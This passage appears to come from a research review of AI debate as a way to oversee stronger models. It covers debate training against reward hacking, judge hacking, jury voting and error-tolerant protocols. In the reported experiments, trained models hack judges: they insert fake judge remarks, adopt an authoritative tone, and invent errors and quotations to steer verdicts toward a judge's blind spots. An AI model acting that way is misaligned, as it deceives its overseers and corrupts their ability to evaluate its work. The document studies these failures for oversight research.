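Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) removed that advantage in the paper behind the blog post, also called *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. RLAIF stands for reinforcement learning from AI feedback, where rewards come from a model's verdicts. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition mathematics, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. They used the known answers to measure accuracy but not to train the debaters. The judge could solve about 67% of the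 problems itself. The model being trained was slightly less accurate than the judge at first but soon overtook it.

In the baseline, Alice writes a solution and the judge decides whether her final answer is right. In the debate version, Bob, who is the same model with different instructions, criticises the solution before the judge decides. His criticism is limited to 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run. The judge gives eight verdicts. Alice's reward is the fraction of verdicts in her favour, and Bob's is the remaining fraction. A third version has no judge and rewards Alice for matching the known answer.

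| Source of Alice's reward | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge after Bob's critique | 74.7% |
| Known answers | 77.3% |

Debate thus closed about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the known answers. The difference was larger later in training, when Alice's accuracy stayed near its peak with debate but fell with the judge alone, even as her reward kept rising. This matters because developers without the answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked and they should stop training. The exact size of the gain is less certain, since Kenton and colleagues pooled runs with different settings and treated several attempts at one problem as independent.

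The baseline shows the usual sign of judge hacking, which is that the judge's approval rises while accuracy against known answers stalls or falls. Kenton and colleagues tracked it with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which compares the judge's verdicts with the truth. If *TP* and *FP* are the numbers of right and wrong answers that the judge approves, and *TN* and *FN* are the numbers of wrong and right answers that it rejects, the coefficient is

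(*TP* × *TN* − *FP* × *FN*) / √((*TP* + *FP*)(*TP* + *FN*)(*TN* + *FP*)(*TN* + *FN*))

It is 1 for a perfect judge and about 0 for one who guesses. Suppose that Alice gives 100 answers early in training and another 100 later, with these invented results:

| | Early | Late |
|---|---|---|
| Alice's right answers | 70 | 68 |
| Right answers the judge approves | 60 | 66 |
| Wrong answers the judge approves | 10 | 26 |
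| Total approved | 70 | 92 |
| Correlation with the truth | 0.52 | 0.27 |

A developer who saw only the approvals would think that Alice had improved a great deal.

In the real baseline, Alice learned to write remarks into her solutions as though the judge or Bob had made them. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of her solutions contained such remarks. She also adopted an authoritative tone and sometimes said the problem was flawed. The judge's explanations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500, and the judge increasingly repeated her steps instead of checking them.

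Taking eight verdicts didn't prevent this. Averaging reduces random variation, but verdicts from one model tend to repeat the same errors. When Yang and colleagues took five votes from their smallest judge instead of one, its accuracy rose only from 46.3% to 48.2%.

Kenton and colleagues also trained on a fifth of the problems, and found that skill at persuading the judge carried over to new problems more easily than skill at mathematics. They suggest that a debater may be able to exploit the same weakness in a judge on almost any question, whereas a mathematical skill helps with only some. If so, a debater could learn a trick from a few questions on which the judge is easy to fool, then use it on most others.

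Two simpler remedies made things worse. Asking the judge to choose the better of two solutions led to faster hacking, because the judge often preferred one for reasons unrelated to correctness. Making Alice write her solution in short numbered steps lowered her peak accuracy, and she eventually hacked the judge more severely than in the baseline.

### The critic can hack the judge too

Bob's word limit turned out to be essential. In early runs without one, his critiques grew longer and longer, he won almost every debate, and Alice's accuracy collapsed. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead to hacking the judge unless developers restrict the debaters. The word limit also has a drawback, because Bob may need more than 150 words to explain a subtle mistake.

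Bob's instructions affected his behavior much less than his reward did. One version told him to be an honest broker and confirm any correct solution, while another told him to present the strongest evidence against Alice. After training, he behaved the same way under both. He pointed out real gaps in her reasoning, quibbled over the wording of problems and rarely conceded, since he got no reward when the judge sided with her.

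Training also taught Alice to ignore an instruction to give wrong answers, and she reached about the same peak accuracy as before. Kenton and colleagues call this a mild test, because a goal acquired through training might be harder to override than an instruction.

They also weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its responses to fewer than fifty words. Bob then bluffed much more, inventing errors and quotations, and the judge often believed him. Letting Alice reply restored most of the lost accuracy, although she also started using emphatic formatting and accusations. With the stronger judge, her reply had made no difference. Elasky and colleagues had found no benefit from rebuttals either, but their critics hadn't learned to bluff.

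A similar experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026) was less reassuring. As Kenton and colleagues describe it, Alice's accuracy in mathematics rose, but Bob learned to exploit the judge with spurious criticism, and this exploitation got worse during training. Kenton and colleagues point to the easier problems in this experiment as a key difference. At the start, the debaters could already solve most of them and the judge could already assess the answers.

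Alice can improve even while her judge gets worse. Suppose the judge approves 90% of her right answers and 40% of her wrong ones. Bob then learns to make everything look bad, and the figures drop to 30% and 5%. The judge now rejects most right answers but still approves them more often than wrong ones, so Alice's training signal is weaker but still pushes her toward right answers. When Alice hacks the judge, by contrast, wrong answers start to earn nearly as much reward as right ones, or more. Elasky and colleagues make the related point that approving a wrong answer teaches a model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, while rejecting a right one only withholds a reward.

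Brown-Cohen and Kenton therefore accept a Bob who lies, though they admit that his behaviour "does not necessarily inspire confidence". They compare him to a highly motivated defence lawyer who argues whatever the facts. They also discard him after training, when users see only Alice's first answer. This is a reasonable defence of debate as a source of rewards, but it fits poorly with the safety case by Buhl and colleagues, which also uses debates to check the system's work after deployment. Developers would learn much less from those checks if the critic objected to everything.

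Another experiment suggests that the judge may be hard to correct even with an honest critic. Kenton and colleagues rewarded Bob for getting the judge to the correct verdict, whether by supporting Alice or opposing her. Bob improved only slowly, although a separate test showed that he could learn to tell Alice's right answers from her wrong ones. The judge's verdicts may have been too inconsistent to give him a clear signal, or too hard to change.

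### Letting the advisers agree

If weak judges struggle with hostile arguments, developers might ask the models to settle their differences first. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares this approach with debate on 620 expert-level questions where two strong models had given different answers and exactly one was right. In the debates, each model had to defend its original answer for five turns. In the collaborative version, the models looked for the point their disagreement depended on, and either could adopt the other's answer after each turn.

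| What the weak judge saw | Judge's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Only the question | 19.6% |
| A debate | 49.2% |
| Two advisers who didn't interact | 57.0% |
| A collaborative discussion | 62.1% |

Collaboration beat debate in ten of twelve combinations of advisers, judge and question set. But the advisers reached agreement at least 96% of the time, and one of the judges accepted 605 of the 607 answers they agreed on. The 62.1% therefore mostly measures how often the advisers agreed on the right answer. The more accurate adviser in each pair was right on 64.6% of these questions before the discussion, so a judge who knew which adviser that was could have done slightly better by accepting its initial answers.

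Collaboration's advantage over debate also depended on having a weak judge. With one pair of advisers, collaboration scored an average of 6.3 points higher than debate with the weakest judges but about 3 points lower with stronger ones.

Jiang and colleagues assume that the advisers generally reason in good faith, and did not train the advisers on the judge's verdicts. That assumption would be hard to keep in training. A judge who approves almost anything the advisers agree on would reward them for agreeing even when they were wrong. They would have no incentive to look for each other's mistakes, which is the main thing debate is supposed to provide. The study's result is therefore better evidence about how to present advice to a weak judge than about how to train the advisers.

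### Cheap verdicts and costly ones

A model judge can produce as many verdicts as training needs, but they all come from one fixed model that the debaters can study. People are slow and expensive, and they make systematic errors too. Their main advantage may be that some of their errors differ from the model's, so a trick that works on the model may fail on them. The advisers trained by Arnesen and colleagues learned some habits that persuaded one model but not another. The researchers didn't test the trained debaters on people.

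The arrangements researchers have tried use human effort before training starts or after it ends. Arnesen and colleagues trained the judge on human verdicts but never updated it on arguments from the new debaters. Kenton and colleagues wrote the judge's instructions, froze the judge, and used a partly automated review to examine what the debaters had learned. Irving and colleagues had originally proposed continuing to collect human verdicts during training so that the judge model could learn from the debaters' latest arguments, but neither team did this.

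For tasks without known answers, Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest measuring progress with a more powerful model that takes no part in training. This would be cheap, but it would miss any error the two models share. Having people give a small share of the verdicts need not be expensive either. If people had judged 1% of the debates in Arnesen and colleagues' training, at ten minutes each, they would have given about 200 verdicts in 33 hours. Neither experiment tested whether 200 verdicts would be enough to notice a new trick and teach the judge model to resist it before the debaters found another.

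## Limiting the damage of judge errors and checking the limit

Occasional human verdicts can correct a judge model only where the people are right, and even a very accurate person may not be accurate enough. Suppose a debate could end on any of 1,000 subclaims, and the judge would get 20 of them wrong. If a researcher picks a subclaim at random, the judge errs 2% of the time. But if Bob, a trained debater, can steer every debate to one of those 20, he can win every debate.

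The list of numbers shows how Bob might do this. Suppose the judge adds every pair correctly except 8 and 13, which it always adds up to 22. Bob wants to defend a total of 92 instead of the correct 91, so he puts the extra 1 in that sum. He says that 92 is 50 + 42, that 42 is 22 + 20, and that 22 is 8 + 13. His other figures are right, so Alice has to challenge the 42, then the 22, and finally the sum of 8 and 13, where the judge sides with Bob.

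Bob doesn't need to know the judge's weak points in advance, because training rewards him whenever he finds one by chance. Suppose each way of supporting a falsehood ends on a different subclaim, and the judge has an independent 2% chance of getting each one wrong. With 35 ways to choose from, the chance that at least one works is about 51%. With 150, it is about 95%. Voudouris (2026), in *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*, a talk on supervising capable AI systems, describes debaters steering arguments towards the judge's "cognitive blind spots".

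### Letting the opponent overrule some answers

Theorists represent the person as an oracle *H*, which may answer the same question differently each time. The safety case's imaginary procedure *M* explores every branch of the argument and queries *H* at the ends of the branches. *M* can repeat a question several times to deal with random errors in *H*. Repeating a question doesn't help with systematic errors, because *H* gives the same wrong answer again, so *M* has to reach its conclusion through other questions.

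Developers may know about some of these errors and be able to work around them. For the rest, they could assume that *H* is wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions from a specified distribution μ, without assuming anything about which ones.

One proposed protocol is designed to be safe under this assumption. In it, Alice argues that a claim is true and Bob argues that it isn't, and either of them may be wrong.

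1. Bob chooses a rule that marks some of the questions the judge might face.
2. The rule may mark at most a fraction ε of the questions in μ.
3. The debate proceeds as usual until it reaches a question for the judge.
4. If Bob's rule marks that question, he replaces the judge's answer with any answer he likes. Otherwise, the judge's answer stands.

Suppose Alice's claim is false, and she would win only because the judge makes mistakes. Those mistakes cover at most a fraction ε of the questions, so Bob can mark exactly those questions and supply the right answers, and Alice loses. But if her claim is true, Bob can abuse the rule by marking the answers she needs and replacing them with false ones. With perfect play and unlimited computing power, Alice therefore wins if and only if she has an argument that survives any change to a fraction ε of the answers.

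If μ consists of 1,000 equally likely questions and ε is 2%, Bob can mark 20 of them. Alice can still win if she has 21 lines of evidence, each sufficient by itself and each resting on a different question. But she can't defend the true total of 91, because a sum depends on every addition and Bob needs to change only one.

Losing therefore doesn't show that Alice's claim is false. Developers could run a second debate in which she defends the opposite claim, but if she loses both, the system has no answer. Irving accepted the same kind of limit on capability for unfamiliar questions.

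Bob can't write his rule down, because it has to cover every question that could arise. Instead, the trainers can save a copy of Bob, called Cliff, at the start of the debate, after Bob has seen the main question. To find out whether Bob's rule marks a question, they ask Cliff, then reset him so that he doesn't remember being asked. OpenAI used the same trick for cross-examination. To enforce the limit, the trainers ask Cliff about a random sample of questions from μ. If ε is 2% and they ask about 1,000 questions, he should mark at most about 20.

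Cliff has to decide which answers to distrust before he knows how the debate will go, which could be very hard. Building up the rule as the debate proceeds would be easier, but different branches of the argument can involve the same question, so the trainers can't simply give each branch its own share of the allowance.

Real debaters also have limited computing power, so Bob can mark only sets of questions that he can describe compactly. That may be enough to cover a bias such as trusting any claim that comes with an impressive statistic, but he could miss errors that follow no pattern. How much of the guarantee still holds for such debaters is an open question.

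### Choosing the questions and the error rate

The protocol's guarantee depends on the distribution μ, and neither of the obvious choices is safe. One is the range of questions people normally answer. Suppose there are a million of these and a person would get 20,000 wrong, so ε is 2%. Trained debaters might bring the judge only questions from those 20,000. The assumption about ε would still be true, but the judge would be wrong every time.

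The other choice is the distribution of questions that trained debaters put to the judge. Developers can observe this distribution by recording debates, but they would still have to assume that the judge is wrong on at most a fraction ε of it. The distribution also changes as the debaters learn.

The allowance can also be far too generous on a narrow subject. Suppose the debate is about whether a particular computer program ever stops running, and an oracle can answer this question for every program. The answers relevant to this program are a tiny fraction of all the oracle's answers, so the allowance lets Bob change every relevant answer. Alice can then win only if she can prove her claim without the oracle.

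The same could happen in a debate about a bridge. If μ covers a million engineering questions and only 500 concern this bridge, an allowance of 20,000 lets Bob control all 500. If the developers limited μ to those 500 questions, he could change only 10, but they would have to assume that the judge is at least 98% accurate on this bridge, not just on engineering as a whole.

A more basic objection is that nobody can measure ε on questions whose true answers are unknown. But more effort sometimes produces better answers, so developers could give a sample of the judge's questions to a team of experts with plenty of time. If the judge disagrees with the experts on 5% of the questions, and the experts are wrong on at most 3%, the judge is wrong on at most 8%. This works only if the developers know which distribution to sample from and have independent reason to believe that the experts' error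 rate is at most 3%.

Another reply is that developers could raise ε until the system stopped making progress on the work they wanted it to do, then lower it slightly. This would give them the most protection possible while keeping the system useful, but they wouldn't know whether that was enough. If the system becomes useless when ε exceeds 1%, and the judge is wrong on 2% of questions, no setting is both safe and useful, but developers following this procedure would still choose one just under 1%.

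### Fragile conclusions and single checks

The burden of allowing for errors depends on how easily a few changed answers can overturn a conclusion. Complexity theorists measure this with block sensitivity. A block is a set of answers that would reverse the conclusion if all of them changed, and the block sensitivity is the largest number of blocks that don't overlap. If a conclusion needs all 100 of its steps to be true, each step is a block by itself, so the block sensitivity is 100. If eight of twelve studies found a drug effective, two of the eight have to change to remove the majority. The eight studies form four separate pairs, so the block sensitivity is 4.

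These numbers also measured the stability of the two arguments in prover-estimator debate. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* connects stability to a fractional version of block sensitivity, in which blocks may overlap but each has a weight, and the weights of the blocks containing any one answer add up to at most 1. For questions with stable arguments, the paper gives a protocol that no other protocol can outperform if it treats human judgement as a black box. To do better, designers would need to know something about how people reach their answers, such as which kinds of question they tend to get wrong.

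A debate may need very few human answers. In the protocol for logic gates by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, the judge reads about 23 bits of a million-gate computation. Twenty of those bits only identify the disputed gate, and the other three are the gate's two inputs and its claimed output. The judge therefore has to judge only whether that output follows from the inputs.

They also analyse a protocol in which the debaters work backwards from the final result. At each gate, one of them chooses which input to follow, until they reach a piece of the original data that the judge can check. The judge reads one bit per layer of gates, plus one, so a computation with 1,024 layers and about a million gates requires reading 1,025 bits instead of 23. In any protocol, if the answer depends on all *n* bits of the original data, the judge must read at least log₂ *n* bits, or 10 bits when *n* is 1,024.

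They prove that the questions debate can settle efficiently are exactly those it can settle with the judge reading a number of bits proportional to log *n*. The result uses a version of PSPACE that allows some extra information for each question length. Letting the judge choose at random what to read doesn't improve on this.

Reading so little makes random errors much less likely. At an error rate of one in 10,000, a person who checked a million steps would make about 100 mistakes, while a person who checked one step would have a one in 10,000 chance of making a mistake. Developers could also use some of the time saved to have several people check that step.

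Systematic errors are different because the liar can influence which step the judge checks. A liar who writes out the computation can put the false step where the judge will accept it, as long as that step affects the result. A liar who criticises the computation can point to a correct step that the judge will reject. The proofs rule out both tactics only because they assume the judge never makes a mistake.

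### When a jury helps

Several judges can vote on the same step. If each errs 20% of the time, independently of the others, a majority of three is wrong when at least two of them err:

3(0.2)²(0.8) + (0.2)³ = 0.104

The error rate therefore falls to 10.4%. With five judges it is 5.8%, and with seven it is 3.3%. But if all seven make the same mistakes, it stays at 20%.

Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026) call for solutions to this problem in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols*. According to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, they show that systematic errors can let dishonest debaters win and argue on theoretical grounds that diverse juries could reduce the risk. In his talk, Voudouris calls juries a partial remedy because aggregation can amplify errors when jurors share a bias.

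Suppose that 100 of 1,000 subclaims are misleading enough to fool most people, and that jurors otherwise err independently.

| Subclaims | One judge errs | A majority of seven errs |
|---|---|---|
| 900 ordinary ones | 10% | 0.3% |
| 100 misleading ones | 60% | 71% |
| One chosen at random | 15% | 7.3% |

An experiment with randomly chosen subclaims would show that the jury halves the error rate. But a dishonest debater who can always steer the debate to a misleading subclaim would win 71% of the time before the jury, compared with 60% before a single judge. A jury protects against this steering only if most jurors would be right about every subclaim the debater can reach.

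Voudouris, Witte and Akata consider this worst case crucial. In the experiments in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, confidence-weighted votes worked best for people. But those experiments measured only the average case, because the debaters had to defend assigned statements.

The benefit of a larger jury depends on how strongly the jurors' errors are correlated. If each of *K* judges errs with probability *e*, and the average correlation between two judges' errors is *r*, the variance of the share of judges who err is

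*e*(1 − *e*)(1 + (*K* − 1)*r*) / *K*

By this measure, *K* judges are worth *K*/(1 + (*K* − 1)*r*) independent ones. Suppose two judges each err in 20% of debates. If their errors were independent, they would err together in 4% of debates. If they instead err together in 11%, *r* is about 0.44, and nine such judges are worth about two independent ones. However many such judges are used, they are worth at most 1/*r*, or about 2.3, independent ones.

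*SLMJury* (2026) uses this formula to explain why juries of small language models barely improved on their best member when judging whether answers were correct. Of the ten possible juries of three drawn from the five best judges, the best was right 89.61% of the time, compared with 89.55% for the best single judge, which needed a third of the computation. When the models debated each other, no debate did better than its strongest member alone. A jury of models that make different mistakes might do better, but to build one, developers would need to know which questions each model gets wrong, which they don't know once the system is in use.

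In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the best model did better alone than the panel did by majority vote, because redundant votes from weaker models diluted the best model's verdicts. These results concern model judges, and people may make more varied mistakes. Researchers could test this by having many people judge the same debates and counting how often they get the same ones wrong.

Jurors' votes can also carry different weights. If jurors err independently and a juror is right with probability *p*, the best weight for that juror's vote is log(*p*/(1 − *p*)). A juror who is right 90% of the time then outweighs five who are each right 60% of the time. UK AISI's *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda on human supervision, asks whether to give less weight to a person's less confident verdicts, or to people whose confidence is a poor guide to their accuracy. If votes are weighted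 by confidence during debate training, debaters could learn to manipulate jurors' confidence. A trick that makes a few jurors certain of the wrong answer would win more often than if all votes counted equally.

### Choosing, training and instructing judges

Developers can try to find judges who make fewer mistakes. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* suggests that the best judges aren't necessarily those with the fewest biases. A biased judge who is willing to adjust when a debater points out the bias could still reward unbiased arguments. A judge who can check facts but doesn't know where to look could rely on an honest debater to show them. A judge is dangerous if they accept misleading evidence and then won't listen to an explanation of what is wrong with it.

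A selection test should therefore measure how candidates respond to correction, as well as how often they are right. Researchers could show each candidate some debates in which their first opinion is wrong and others in which it is right. A good judge would abandon the wrong opinions and keep the right ones. The test needs both kinds of debate because someone who always gives in to the latest argument would do perfectly whenever their first opinion is wrong.

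Selecting judges with good records may help less than those records suggest, because the best record in any group may be partly luck. To find out how much selection helps, researchers would have to choose judges by their results in one set of debates and measure their accuracy in another.

Training doesn't eliminate bias. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* notes that even trained judges show anchoring, hindsight bias and errors in statistical reasoning. Training might work better against specific bad habits, such as ending a debate too early, although *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* suggests that a stronger incentive to be right might be enough to fix that habit.

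UK AISI lists several other measures as open questions:

- Judges could have more time to reflect. This would leave developers with fewer verdicts to train on, and people may need to learn which questions deserve the time. Ideally they would decide quickly on both very easy and very hard ones.
- Judges could question the stronger system directly. The agenda asks which questions help most, and whether people tend to choose informative ones.
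- Weaker AI assistants could help the judge, though people may ignore their advice or follow it slavishly.
- Judges could look for signs that a speaker is trustworthy, such as tone, confidence or crispness.

The last idea seems the riskiest for debate, because debaters trained on the verdicts would learn to imitate any sign in the text that judges trust. The agenda also suggests using interpretability tools to look for such signs in a model's internal computations. Signs found there might be harder for a debater to fake.

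Experimenters have tested only a few of these measures on debates with human judges. Weighting votes by confidence did slightly better than simple majority voting, but letting judges talk to each other, or to two language models, brought no clear gain after the debate. Choosing judges by their record, training them, requiring a second round and letting Bob overrule some answers all appear to be untested. According to the agenda, recent experiments with people haven't used cross-examination, and nobody has tried prover-estimator debate with human participants. No experiment has tested any of these measures against debaters trained to get past them.

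Better judges might still not be good enough. In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues identify five bottlenecks in human supervision: biased and context-sensitive judgement, contested values, limited attention, limited ability to reason about what would have happened otherwise, and too little expertise to verify the work. Selection and training might reduce bias and lapses of attention, but they can do much less about missing expertise when the system knows more than any available judge.

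In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues also consider interfaces that direct reviewers to the important decisions, and structured methods for groups of experts. They expect all such measures to be insufficient because human judgement is fundamentally limited.

### Trials on questions with known answers

To check whether these measures work, researchers need questions that are hard for the judge but have known answers. Bowkis and colleagues suggest having non-experts judge questions that an expert can settle, with the expert's answer taken as correct. Alternatively, people could judge work on research problems that were solved after the AI system's training data ends, so the system can't have memorised the solutions.

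Establishing a low error rate takes many trials. If a judge makes no mistakes in 300 debates, researchers can be about 95% confident that the true error rate is below 1%. To show that it is below 0.1%, they need about 3,000 debates without a mistake, which would take 500 hours at ten minutes per debate.

These figures apply only to debates like the ones in the trial, so the debaters should train against the same judge, or a model of it, before the trial. Otherwise the trial measures how often the judge errs when no debater has learned to lead it into errors.

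Developers then have to extend the result to questions without known answers. Bowkis and colleagues discuss a similar problem, in which an AI system trains on tasks people can evaluate in the hope that it will perform well on tasks they can't. This relies on three claims, which for a judge would be roughly these:

1. Accuracy on the test questions is a reliable guide to accuracy on the questions that matter.
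2. That remains true once the system is in use.
3. The accuracy measured in the trial also persists once the system is in use.

They worry less about changes between training and use, because developers can keep training on new data. The link between the test questions and the real ones is harder to establish, because nobody can directly measure accuracy on questions they can't evaluate. They suggest that researchers could either develop a theory that predicts how behaviour carries over from one task to another or find better ways to evaluate the hard tasks, for example through scalable oversight. But using debate for that evaluation would be circular if the purpose is to find out whether debate works.

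Recursive debate does offer a narrower basis for extending the result, because the subclaims that reach the judge may be familiar even if the main questions are new. Suppose debates about a new safety technique usually end on whether a particular experiment had a suitable control group. If the judge has a good record on such subclaims in biology and economics, against debaters trained to exploit mistakes, that record is relevant evidence. Developers would have to check where the new debates end and treat any unfamiliar type of subclaim as untested.

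Results from trials with model judges are harder to apply to people. Kenton and colleagues caution that their judge and debaters had similar architectures and training data, and that people overseeing a superhuman system might fail in qualitatively different ways.

Developers can also look for some errors without knowing the right answers, by rewording a subclaim without changing its meaning and checking whether the verdict changes. If rewording reverses 8% of verdicts, the average error rate across the two wordings is at least 4%, because one verdict in each reversed pair must be wrong. UK AISI proposes testing how small changes affect oversight protocols with human participants, and says it knows of no earlier work on this. Passing such a test doesn't establish that a judge is reliable, because the judge could make the same mistake under every wording.

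### Evidence that fails together

Bowkis and colleagues are most concerned about tasks that have no clear evaluation criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Their main example is deciding how much an experiment on one AI system reveals about whether another is secretly pursuing its own goals. Splitting a large question into parts doesn't remove such judgements, because some of the parts will require them too. It helps only if people judge the parts more accurately than the whole.

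Expert agreement isn't a reliable check on these tasks. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted, without good evidence, that light travelled through a substance called the ether. A trial that treated their answers as correct would have marked the right verdict wrong. Later experiments corrected the physicists, but Bowkis and colleagues argue that developers can't rely on such correction, because they might deploy a dangerous system before discovering that their assessment was wrong.

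They also warn against counting related evidence as if it were independent. Suppose a developer starts out thinking there is an even chance that a system is dangerous. Ten papers each report evidence that is twice as likely if the system is safe. If the papers are independent, the odds in favour of safety become 2¹⁰ to 1, and the risk falls to about 0.1%. Now suppose that all ten rely on the same theory of how AI systems behave, that there is still a 10% chance that the theory is wrong, and that the papers are worthless if it is. The risk is then

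0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.5 ≈ 0.051

or about 5%, even though no paper contains an error of its own.

The checks on a judge can be related in the same way. A developer might report that the judge did well in trials, that seven jurors usually agreed, that experts confirmed a sample of the verdicts, and that rewording the subclaims made little difference. If the judge, the jurors, the experts and the researchers who wrote the answer key share a misconception, all four checks will look good. Training makes this more likely to matter, because it favours the errors that reviewers are least likely to catch.

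Comparing pieces of evidence two at a time may not reveal the connection between them. Suppose each of three papers has a 50% chance of being flawed, but the number of flawed papers is always odd. Any two of the papers look independent, but someone who assumed all three were independent would calculate a one in eight chance that none is flawed, when at least one always is.

Bowkis and colleagues say that existing oversight methods don't handle such connections satisfactorily. Debate, for instance, usually treats a claim as a deductive argument, whose conclusion follows if every part is true. Prover-estimator debate lets the estimator give a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims, but this helps only if the estimator knows how the subclaims are connected.

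They suggest reducing the amount of evidence that people have to combine. One AI agent would periodically replace a large body of research with a few new pieces of work designed to convey its findings. A second agent would see only the new work and try to predict the conclusions of the original research, and the first agent's score would depend on how accurate those predictions were. People could check a few documents more carefully than thousands. But if the original research relied on a shared false assumption, the first agent could repeat it in the new work and still score well.
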